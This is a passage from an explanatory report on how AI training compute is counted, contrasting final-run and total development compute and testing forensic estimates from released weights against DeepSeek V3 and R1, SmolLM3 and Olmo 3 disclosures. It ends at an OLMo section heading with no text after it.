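# Final-run compute and total development compute: what forensic analysis of released AI models cannot see

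## Final-run compute, development compute and what finished weights record

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short program that runs text through them. Training sets those numbers. The developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. This stage, called pre-training, is usually the largest and covers trillions of tokens. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, then often applies reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers (called rollouts), a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some companies then publish the finished weights for anyone to download, and these are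 called released weights.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Policymakers increasingly use it as a proxy for a model's capabilities and risks, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). But developers who release weights often disclose little about how they made them. A release's documentation may omit even the base model that the developer started from, according to *TokenPrint* (2026), a study of how to trace one model's descent from another.

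Model forensics tries to infer from a model's weights and behaviour how it was made. A perfect analysis would give the final-run compute, which is the compute used in the pre-training and post-training that directly produced the released weights, including rollouts. Development compute is larger because it covers all the compute the developer used to arrive at that model, including unsuccessful experiments.

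### Two ways to count a training run

One method counts operations from the model's shape. In a forward pass, which turns input into a prediction, each parameter multiplies one number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter per token, or 2ND for N parameters and D training tokens. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, needs two matrix products of the same size: one gives the correction for the weights themselves, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. That adds 4ND. The total is

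C = 6ND

and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives it matrix by matrix. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) work out 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The rule needs two adjustments. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks and a token passes through only a few of them. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, the ones each token uses. The rule also omits the work of comparing tokens with one another (attention). In a typical design, the ratio of this omitted work to the counted work grows in proportion to the length of the text. For a model with an internal width of 8,000, the omitted work is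 about a tenth of the counted work at 6,400 tokens and equals it at 64,000.

The other method starts from the machines:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Using the chip's peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

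For 6ND to match that last figure, a model with 1 billion parameters would need about 110 trillion training tokens. The table of open models in *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists 36 trillion for Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with eight times the parameters. So either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the reported hours include work that 6ND leaves out, such as running a second model alongside. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. But the hardware method captures work that the operation count misses.

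Someone with only the weights can read the parameter count, N, from the file. The file doesn't record the number of training tokens, D, or the chip-hours used, and analysts can only estimate them indirectly.

Published figures also differ in what they cover. By the usual convention, stated in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a figure covers the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. In practice, some figures leave out stages. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small model, counts pre-training, distillation and fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, and warns that its figures for rival models cover varying stages. For one rival it counts only a late phase of 1 trillion tokens. Such differences mattered less when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's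 *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a growing part of the improvement in models has since come from post-training. An experiment with chess models gives some reason to expect this shift to continue. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess and looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Chess models that small are weak evidence about commercial systems, but the result is consistent with the shift toward post-training.

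### The ledger of development compute

In the entries below, an ablation is a test run in which the developer changes or removes one part of the training recipe to see what it contributes. Scaling experiments train a series of small models to predict how a large one will perform. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Synthetic data is training data that a model generated. A reward model is an auxiliary model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

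| Entry | Trace in the released weights |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training | Strong: the weights are its product, though the file gives N and not D |
| Final post-training, with its rollouts | Partial: comparison with the base model shows which weights moved, not how many rollouts it took |
| Ablations and scaling experiments | None, beyond the design the developer settled on |
| Failed, restarted or abandoned runs | None |
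| Teacher models | Partial: sometimes the teacher's identity, not its compute |
| Synthetic-data generation, discarded samples included | Partial for samples used in training, none for discarded ones |
| Auxiliary models such as reward models | Indirect: their scores steered the changes to the weights |
| Models never released | None, unless one served as a teacher |
| AI agents used for research | None |

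Pre-training leaves a detailed imprint on a model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that every training example influences the final model, while later examples weaken the effect of earlier ones. If a suspect model predicts the texts of someone else's training run better the later they came in that run, the suspect model probably descends from it. The test needs the order of the original training examples, so it suits a developer who kept records and wants to prove copying. It does not measure how much training took place. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), which looks for data that would reproduce a model's fine-tuning, has the same limit. Its method takes the starting weights and the number of training steps as given, and the number of steps is a large part of what a compute estimate would need.

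Reinforcement learning changes fewer of a model's weights than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5–96% of the parameters had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The share of changed weights doesn't track the compute used. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters changed in 31.5% of its weights, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model that went through more than 8,000 steps, changed in 14%. The comparison is possible only where the developer has also published the base model.

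Rollouts are even harder to recover, because generating text and training on it take different amounts of compute. Generation needs only the forward pass, which takes 2N operations per token, while training takes 6N. If a developer generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, generation takes 20N operations and training takes 6N, and nothing in the weights distinguishes that case from one where the developer trained on every token. The same is true of discarded synthetic data.

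Analysts can sometimes identify the teacher a model was distilled from. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small students distilled from three known teachers, keeping the 19 students that had improved and trying to pick each one's teacher from four candidates. The first method scored each candidate's outputs by how probable the student found them. It named the right teacher 28.6% of the time for one teacher and never for the other two, where guessing would score 25%. The second method subtracted the score that an earlier checkpoint of the same student gave to the same text, and it named the right teacher every time. It therefore requires an earlier checkpoint and the ability to query the teacher, so outsiders cannot use it to identify a teacher that a company never released. Even a correct match does not provide a compute figure.

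Ablations and failed runs leave no trace in the finished weights, and they can use a lot of compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs of 3,534 training runs for the speech model Moshi, provided by its developer, the French laboratory Kyutai. Training the final versions took less than 4% of the compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, ablations and safety studies 11%, and design and tuning the remaining 71%. These shares exclude the language model that Kyutai first built as Moshi's backbone. Moshi's design was unusually novel, so 4% is probably near the low end for a final run.

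Research agents are the newest use of development compute and the one with the least data. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, a detailed account of building the open Olmo 3 models, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) note that systems that use language models to revise training recipes could raise development costs further, but they give no figure.

Some categories of development compute overlap. An unreleased model may also be the teacher model, in which case its compute counts only once. Basic research may contribute to several later models, and no arithmetic rule determines how much of its compute to assign to each. Casper and colleagues accept that some such grey areas are unavoidable, and ask developers to itemise and justify their choices.

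### Hidden share and development multiplier

The hidden share is the fraction of development compute that lies outside the final run. The development multiplier is development compute divided by final-run compute. Suppose a final run takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and everything else on the ledger takes 6 × 10²⁴. Development compute is then 8 × 10²⁴, the hidden share is 75% and the multiplier is 4. In general

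multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − hidden share)

which means that small errors matter a great deal near the top of the range. A hidden share of 90% is a multiplier of 10, and one of 95% is a multiplier of 20. Moshi shows how far the multiplier can vary inside a single project: López-Rauhut and colleagues put it at about 6.5 for the fairly standard language backbone and about 40 for the main speech model.

### Dollars, chip-hours and FLOP

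Few developers log FLOP for their experiments. What outsiders get is spending or chip-hours, and these give a different hidden share for the same project. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between the units like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose a company pays $2 an hour for identical chips and spends $20 million on a final run and $80 million on the rest of development. Measured in dollars or chip-hours, the hidden share is 80% and total compute is 5 times that of the final run. If the final run reaches 40% utilisation and the rest only 20%, because experiments involve more waiting, debugging and crashed jobs, the rest uses four times the hours at half the efficiency and so performs only twice the FLOP. Measured in FLOP, the hidden share falls to 67% and the multiplier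 to 3. Denain and Wu are therefore right that lower utilisation in research makes the gap smaller in FLOP, while Morrison and colleagues wrongly conclude that it would make the gap larger.

The correction can shrink or reverse when the final run contains a lot of reinforcement learning, because that stage also uses chips poorly. In Olmo 3, the chips that updated the weights sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and fine-tuning. People outside the companies know little about the figure for reinforcement learning, as shown by the two ranges Denain and Wu assume, 5–20% in their text and 1–10% in their appendix.

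Measurements from Olmo 3 also show the effect of the choice of unit. Its developers trained on H100 chips but generated synthetic data on a different machine, with AMD chips. Each AMD chip holds two processors, which the hours below count as separate chips. Each processor draws about a third as much power as an H100. The shares below are calculated from the totals that Morrison and colleagues report for the whole family of models.

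| How the work is measured | Hidden share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| H100 hours, without data generation | 82.2% | 5.6 |
| Chip energy, without data generation | 80.9% | 5.2 |
| Operating emissions (calculated from energy), with data generation | 84.1% | 6.3 |
| All chip-hours added together, with data generation | 88.7% | 8.9 |

The last row treats an hour on one AMD processor as equal to an hour on an H100. Morrison and colleagues also add these hours together in their overall total, but warn that the two processors are not directly comparable in computing capability. None of the four is measured in FLOP.

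### Why a compute cap depends on the ledger

A compute cap can limit a single training run, the rate at which an actor computes, or all the compute an actor holds. Under a cap on single runs, a developer with a multiplier of 5 can train its final model right at the limit and use four times that amount on other development work, as long as no single run exceeds the limit. The cap also gives it a reason to shift compute into that other work, such as training a teacher model or generating a large stock of data. For this reason, Casper and colleagues want the count to cover all the compute a project uses, with exemptions for openly available resources and for work that only reduces risks to society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended a narrower count that leaves out discarded branches. The narrower count is easier to apply and is the only one that released weights can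 help an outsider check. Under a cap on all of an actor's compute, a forensic estimate gives a minimum. It could expose a violation if the final run alone exceeded the limit, but an estimate below the limit would not establish that the developer had complied.

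## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: how far the published weights take an analyst

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of its model V3 in December 2024. It also published a technical report giving the model's size, the number of training tokens and the chip-hours used, figures that many developers keep private. V3 is therefore a good test of model forensics, because an analyst can estimate the final-run compute from the weights alone and then check the estimate against the report.

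V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For pre-training, the operation count is

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is also a handy yardstick for proposed treaty limits on single runs. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much.

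Training took 2.788 million chip-hours in total on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in this kind of arithmetic. DeepSeek priced the hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second each, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so the operation count implies a utilisation of 33%. The figure for pre-training alone is slightly higher, around 35%, because the total hours include later stages whose tokens aren't counted in the 14.8 trillion. Both figures fall within Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%.

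The utilisation figure depends on which peak speed is used. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and utilisation against that peak is only about 17%. An analyst estimating compute from the hardware would need to know the number format as well as the hours. Still, the published tokens and hours are consistent with each other, which is some evidence that DeepSeek reported both honestly. It isn't proof, since a developer could understate both in the same proportion.

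### Reading the parameter count

Without the technical report, an analyst could still work out N from the published files. The dimensions of the arrays in the weight files give the total parameter count, and the settings file needed to run the model gives the number of experts each token uses.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on two later models, gives enough detail to show how parameters are counted. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 61 layers. Each layer has 385 expert blocks, and a token passes through seven of them. Each block has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072, for a total of 66 million parameters. Together, the blocks contain 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, and the seven used in each layer contain 28 billion of its 49 billion active ones. Attention and other shared parts make up most of the rest.

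So N adds almost no error to the compute estimate, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from D, the number of training tokens. Doubling the estimate of D doubles the estimate of compute.

### Guessing the tokens from what other developers do

The simplest approach is to assume that the developer trained on about as many tokens as others did at the time. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models, released earlier in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba had used up to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. With those values for D, an analyst would have estimated V3's final-run compute at 3.3–4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at most about 22% too high.

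That is a good result, but it depends on DeepSeek having followed that year's usual practice, and on the analyst choosing the right practice to assume. Analysts often use a ratio of tokens to parameters instead of a flat token count, and DeepSeek's own models show that estimates based on a ratio can be badly wrong.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
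|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Applying V3's ratio of 22 tokens per total parameter to the later models gives 35 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, which is close, and 6.3 trillion for V4-Flash, a fifth of the true number. V3's ratio per active parameter does worse on both, giving 20 trillion for V4-Pro and 5 trillion for V4-Flash. DeepSeek seems to have assembled one large body of text and trained both models on nearly all of it, whatever their size. V4-Pro's token count would have been accurate to within a few per cent as an estimate for V4-Flash, but V3's would have been too low by half.

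Researchers who need figures for many models at once have little choice but to work this way. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) estimated the training emissions of 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. They sorted the models into three tiers by how much the developers had disclosed. For the middle tier they filled gaps with patterns from the well-documented models, and for the lowest they used rough assumptions. Their total is about 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, give or take 24,000. That 40% uncertainty is probably larger for any single model, because some of the individual errors should cancel in the total. The bigger problem for a regulator is that a developer with something to hide is the most likely to have departed from the pattern.

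### Working backwards from the loss

A more principled approach starts from how well the model predicts text. The measure is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, that predicts the loss from N and D:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

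E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite training text. Since an analyst knows N and can measure L on the released model, it looks possible to solve for D:

D = (B ÷ (L − E − A ÷ N^α))^(1/β)

But the third term is tiny once a developer has trained on trillions of tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law in 2024, after finding that the original constants did not fit DeepMind's own data well, and obtained B ≈ 2,085 and β ≈ 0.366. With these constants, the third term is 0.0316 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.0245 at 30 trillion. Doubling the training text, and so the compute, lowers the predicted loss by only 0.007, out of a total of nearly 2.

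Small errors in the loss therefore cause large errors in D. If the true value of D is 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7 trillion when the analyst's loss figure is 0.01 too high and 42 trillion when it is 0.01 too low. If the figure is more than 0.032 too low, the formula has no solution.

An analyst can't realistically get the loss right to within 0.01, because the loss depends on the text. Code is easier to predict than prose, and the law's constants apply to the mixture of text in DeepMind's experiments. The analyst would need a law fitted to DeepSeek's own mixture, vocabulary and training recipe. Even the choice between published fits matters. With DeepMind's original constants, going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.015, twice as much as in the refit.

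Mixtures of experts make this worse. DeepMind fitted the law to ordinary models, in which every token uses every parameter, so it isn't clear whether N for V3 should be the 37 billion parameters each token uses or the full 671 billion. The second term is 0.102 with 37 billion and 0.037 with 671 billion, a difference of 0.065, which is about nine times the effect of doubling the training text.

Scaling laws are also delicate in their intended use, predicting a large run from small ones. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tests scaling-law methods on thousands of checkpoints from small language models and image-text matching models. For the language models, it fitted laws to runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and predicted the loss at twenty times that compute. No single combination of methods for choosing the small runs and fitting the curve was best for both kinds of model. The largest language-model run in the data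 took 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and V3 took about 11,000 times as much.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores instead of the loss introduces a different error, because training recipes improve. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the base version of V4-Flash beats the base version of V3.2, a successor to V3 with the same parameter counts, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek attributes this to better architecture, data and training methods. By the operation count, however, V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than the original V3, so an analyst who inferred compute from benchmark scores would have wrongly ranked V4-Flash above V3.

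### Memorised text and traces in the weights

An analyst can also ask how much text a model has stored, rather than how well it predicts. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for V3, its capacity would be 2.4 trillion bits. If each token of ordinary text also carries about 3 bits that the model can't predict from the preceding words, roughly 0.8 trillion tokens would fill it. Tests showing that the model was full would then imply that DeepSeek had trained it on at least that many tokens.

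If the assumptions hold, this estimate is a lower bound, but it is eighteen times below the actual number of training tokens. Once a model has reached its storage capacity, training on more text doesn't increase the amount it stores, so the method can't distinguish 1 trillion tokens from 15 trillion. The largest models in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters, so applying its storage rate to much larger models is a guess, as is assuming that mixture-of-experts models store text at the same rate.

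Other researchers have looked for traces of the training process in the weights. The usual method is to train many models with known settings, then train another model to predict those settings from the weights. Eilertsen and colleagues did this in 2020 with about 16,000 small image classifiers, predicting details such as the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). Doing the same for V3 would require many similar models trained on known and varied numbers of tokens, each costing millions of dollars.

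The overall size of the weights is also probably a poor guide to how long training lasted. Like most developers, DeepSeek uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For most of V4-Flash's training, the shrinkage was 0.0027% a step (a learning rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ times a decay setting of 0.1). At that rate, a step's direct contribution fades to about a third after 37,000 steps. The run lasted about 424,000 steps, so the final size of the weights mostly reflects settings from late in training. Finer patterns in the weights may preserve more of the training history, but the tests so far involve far smaller models.

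The last approach is to recover the training data and count it. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* describes a method that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then searches a large public collection for texts whose gradients (the weight changes that training on them would cause) add up to a change in the same direction. In one test on sorting news articles, a model trained on 1,000 texts chosen this way reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for a model trained on random texts and 88% for one trained on the real data.

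That is useful, but it doesn't show how much data a model was trained on. The real fine-tuning set had 10,000 examples, and the researchers themselves chose how many texts to select (1,000). The texts they found were substitutes from Wikipedia that had a similar effect on the model. Applying the method to V3's pre-training would require DeepSeek's random initial weights, which outsiders don't have. It would also involve far more data. The fine-tuning examples had at most 64 tokens each, so at most 640,000 in all, and V3 was trained on 23 million times as many.

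| Method | What it needs besides the weights | What it gives for D | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms for the period | Token counts of similar models | An estimate that assumes a common recipe | V3 and V4: from nearly exact to six times too low |
| Inverting a scaling law | A law fitted to the same recipe and text | An estimate that assumes a recipe, with a range too wide to use | Forward predictions only, on runs up to 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
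| Memorisation capacity | Bits stored per parameter | A lower bound, under 1 trillion for V3 | About 1.5 billion parameters |
| Weight statistics | Many similar models with known settings | An estimate valid only for models like those | Small image classifiers |
| Recovering training data | Starting weights, optimiser and number of steps | No count; each text proved to be in the data adds to a lower bound | 3 billion parameters |

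Only estimates based on industry norms work at the scale of V3, and they use little information from the weights beyond the parameter count, N. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 30 trillion tokens without disclosing it, an analyst in December 2024 would most likely still have estimated 3–4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, little more than half the true figure.

### R1 and the count of rollouts

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The company started from V3's pre-trained weights and trained them further, mostly with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* published in an expanded version that September, gives enough detail to count the rollouts.

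DeepSeek first trained a trial model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. At each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing 512 rollouts per step and 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. Generating a token takes 2N operations. Processing it with a reference model, a recent copy that keeps the training from drifting too far, takes another 2N, and updating the weights takes 6N. The total is 10N per token, compared with 6N in pre-training. For R1-Zero, simple programs checked the answers. In the later training of R1, reward models also scored some of the rollouts. They had the same architecture as R1, so each token they scored took another 2N operations.

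An outsider can calculate an upper limit on the number of tokens because DeepSeek capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. If every rollout had reached the cap, the total would be 211 billion tokens and 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.4% of V3's pre-training compute. The 10N rule leaves out attention, which adds substantial compute at these lengths, but most rollouts were probably well short of the cap.

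The operation count can be checked against the machine records. R1-Zero ran on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. At peak speed those chips could have performed 3.6 × 10²³ operations in that time, so even if every rollout had reached maximum length, utilisation would have been only 22%, not counting attention operations. That fits the earlier evidence from Olmo 3 that reinforcement learning uses chips poorly. The choice of unit matters here too, because R1-Zero's training was at most 2.4% of V3's by this operation count but 3.6% in chip-hours.

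All of these inputs come from the paper, and an analyst could not have found them in the weights. The training method explains part of the reason. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the rollouts for the same question with each other. Each rollout gets a score called an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

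Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Generating those answers uses compute but leaves the weights unchanged, apart from the small pull towards the reference model. Equal rewards are common once a model is good at a task. If it answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all 16 answers will be correct in 44% of cases.

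An analyst can't tell from the finished model's ability how its training was split between pre-training and reinforcement learning, either. Shen and colleagues tried 36 combinations of the two in their chess experiments. Models with more pre-training scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and improved faster during it. A given score could therefore come from long pre-training and few rollouts, or from short pre-training and many rollouts.

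When a developer leaves out the chip-hours, researchers usually turn to its other documents. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the costs of several reinforcement-learning projects. Without running times for Open-Reasoner-Zero, it estimates the chip-hours from the training recipes in the project's public code. For PRIME-Zero, it multiplies the published time per step by the number of steps. Both methods need information that a company can keep private.

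### What R1's own bill includes

According to DeepSeek's supplement to the paper, training R1 took about 80 hours on the same 512 chips, or 41,000 chip-hours, and generating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. Including R1-Zero, the total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Training V3 took nineteen times as many chip-hours.

R1-Zero accounts for a large part of the disclosed post-training compute. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base weights rather than from R1-Zero, fine-tuning them on thousands of reasoning examples that R1-Zero had written and that V3 and human annotators had tidied up. In effect, R1-Zero was a teacher for R1, as R1 later was for several smaller models. If only the 41,000 GPU hours count as R1's own post-training, the hidden remainder is 72% of the disclosed post-training compute but less than 4% of all disclosed compute, which includes V3's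 training.

R1's weights do not show all the compute used to produce its fine-tuning data. DeepSeek assembled about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. One pass of training on them takes about 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's pre-training compute. But to get the reasoning examples, DeepSeek had a model answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. Generating the discarded answers used compute that had no effect on R1's weights.

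The $294,000 excludes some work. DeepSeek ran earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The paper also reports ablations, such as one on a reward for answering in a single language, and a comparison of GRPO with an older algorithm on a smaller model.

### The "$6 million model"

R1's release drew sudden attention to DeepSeek's costs, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia's share price fell by 17%. Many accounts said that a Chinese company had matched the best American models for $6 million, a figure rounded up from V3's $5.576 million.

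DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covers only final-run compute. According to Heise's *DeepSeek*, a German news report on the dispute, the company multiplied its chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s by a hypothetical rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated that the total covered only the official training run, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments".

The confusion came from comparing the $5.6 million with figures that covered different costs. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of the release, repeats the number and describes it as a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. That ratio is meaningful only if the other models' figures also cover a single run at rental prices. Many readers also took the $5.6 million as the cost of R1, whose own costs DeepSeek had not yet published.

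Some critics of the number also overstated their case. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter essay, argued that the cited numbers were "not yet true". Its author later added a note that this was aimed mostly at the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusion itself. People were still misreading the figure a year later. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI research tools, presents an AI model's check of a sentence about V3 as a correct example. The model caught an incorrect chip-hour count, but it also wrongly called the $5.6 million a community estimate missing from DeepSeek's report, which does contain the figure.

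DeepSeek's total spending is much less certain. Heise judged that the $5.6 million was probably a small part of it and pointed to an analysis by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, with tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders can't check that estimate, which rests largely on the firm's own research. Even if it is right, it covers equipment that a company uses for years to serve customers and train many models, so dividing it by $5.576 million, which gives almost 290, does not produce a useful development multiplier for V3.

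Running the disclosed cluster of 2,048 chips for a year yields 17.9 million chip-hours, 6.4 times what V3's training took, so DeepSeek could have reached a multiplier of about 6 on that cluster alone. The multiplier was 5.6 for the Olmo 3 family, measured in H100 hours, and 6.5 for the language model behind Moshi. If V3's was similar, its development cost $31–36 million at the same rental price. That is a guess by analogy, and it is probably low if DeepSeek tried many designs before settling on V3's. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If it did, it also benefited from the compute behind those models, which none of these figures include.

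An analyst can still count pre-training operations from DeepSeek's 2026 reporting, since *DeepSeek-V4* gives both parameters and tokens. The count for V4-Pro is about three times that for V3, but it leaves out more. When the loss jumped during pre-training, an automatic system went back to an earlier point and repeated the steps in a slower, safer mode, though DeepSeek describes the overall overhead as negligible. The larger omission is in post-training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilled more than ten of them into a single model. Distillation takes 10N operations per token if one specialist of the same size processes each token the student generates, and 28N if ten do. Neither figure includes training the specialists.

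## SmolLM3, OLMo and BLOOM: the hidden share counted run by run

DeepSeek has not published how much compute its experiments used, but a few developers of open models do publish this information, or enough of it to work out the hidden share by addition. Most are universities and non-profit institutes, though the clearest figures come from a company, Hugging Face.

### SmolLM3: 437,760 chip-hours

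SmolLM3 is a language model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Hugging Face trained it on 11 trillion tokens and released it in July 2025. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) lists how long pre-training took. That time includes mid-training, a late phase that uses a smaller, higher-quality selection of text.

| Phase | Chips | Days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
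| Main run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pre-training | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Ablations for mid-training | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384 and 192 | 3 and 4 | 46,080 |

Everything except the main run adds up to 161,280 chip-hours, which gives a hidden share of 37% and a multiplier of 1.6. These figures use the 15 days listed for the pre-training ablations in the playbook's table. The playbook's text gives 20 days, which would raise the share to 40% and the multiplier to 1.7.

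Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations, mostly of two kinds. The smaller kind trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes a day and a half on eight H100s, or about 300 chip-hours. The larger kind trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which takes nearly seven times as many operations. The 69,120 chip-hours would cover about 230 of the smaller runs or 34 of the larger.

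The team tested changes to the architecture on a fixed mixture of training text (English web pages, mathematics and code), and tested different mixtures on a fixed model. Any change that raised benchmark scores, or made the model more efficient to run without lowering them, became part of the baseline for the next test.

One such test compared two designs for attention. In the standard design, each of a model's attention heads keeps its own record of the preceding text, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one record. Hugging Face's release announcement, *SmolLM3*, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with grouped-query attention did as well as one with the standard design. An analyst can see from SmolLM3's settings file that it uses grouped-query attention, but the file would look the same if Hugging Face had copied the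 design from Llama without testing it.

The team restarted the main run after about a trillion tokens because the model was scoring worse than its smaller predecessor, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, had at the same stage. The fault was in tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each weight matrix across several chips. Each chip filled its part of the matrix with random starting values, but every chip used the same random seed, so the parts began as copies of each other. The small ablations had not revealed this because they used a 1-billion-parameter model, which fits on one chip and doesn't need tensor parallelism.

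Hugging Face fixed the seed and started again from new random weights. A trillion tokens is an eleventh of the run, or about 25,000 chip-hours at the main run's pace. That is close to the 27,648 chip-hours that 384 chips use in three days, so the other 18,432 chip-hours in that line of the table presumably went to debugging.

For SmolLM3, converting chip-hours to FLOP may not shrink the hidden share as Denain and Wu expect it to for research in general. The main run used about 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies only 20% utilisation if all the chips were H100s. The smaller ablations processed 42,000 tokens per chip per second, or about 25% utilisation. But the hours in the table are whole days on a whole cluster, so if some chips sat idle between tests, the hidden share in FLOP would be lower than this comparison suggests.

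The table leaves out all post-training and most of the work of preparing the text, because SmolLM3 used public datasets that, according to Hugging Face's summary for EU transparency rules, their original curators had processed. It also leaves out the compute used to develop DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which generated reasoning examples for some of the later training data.

### OLMo: from a third to four-fifths

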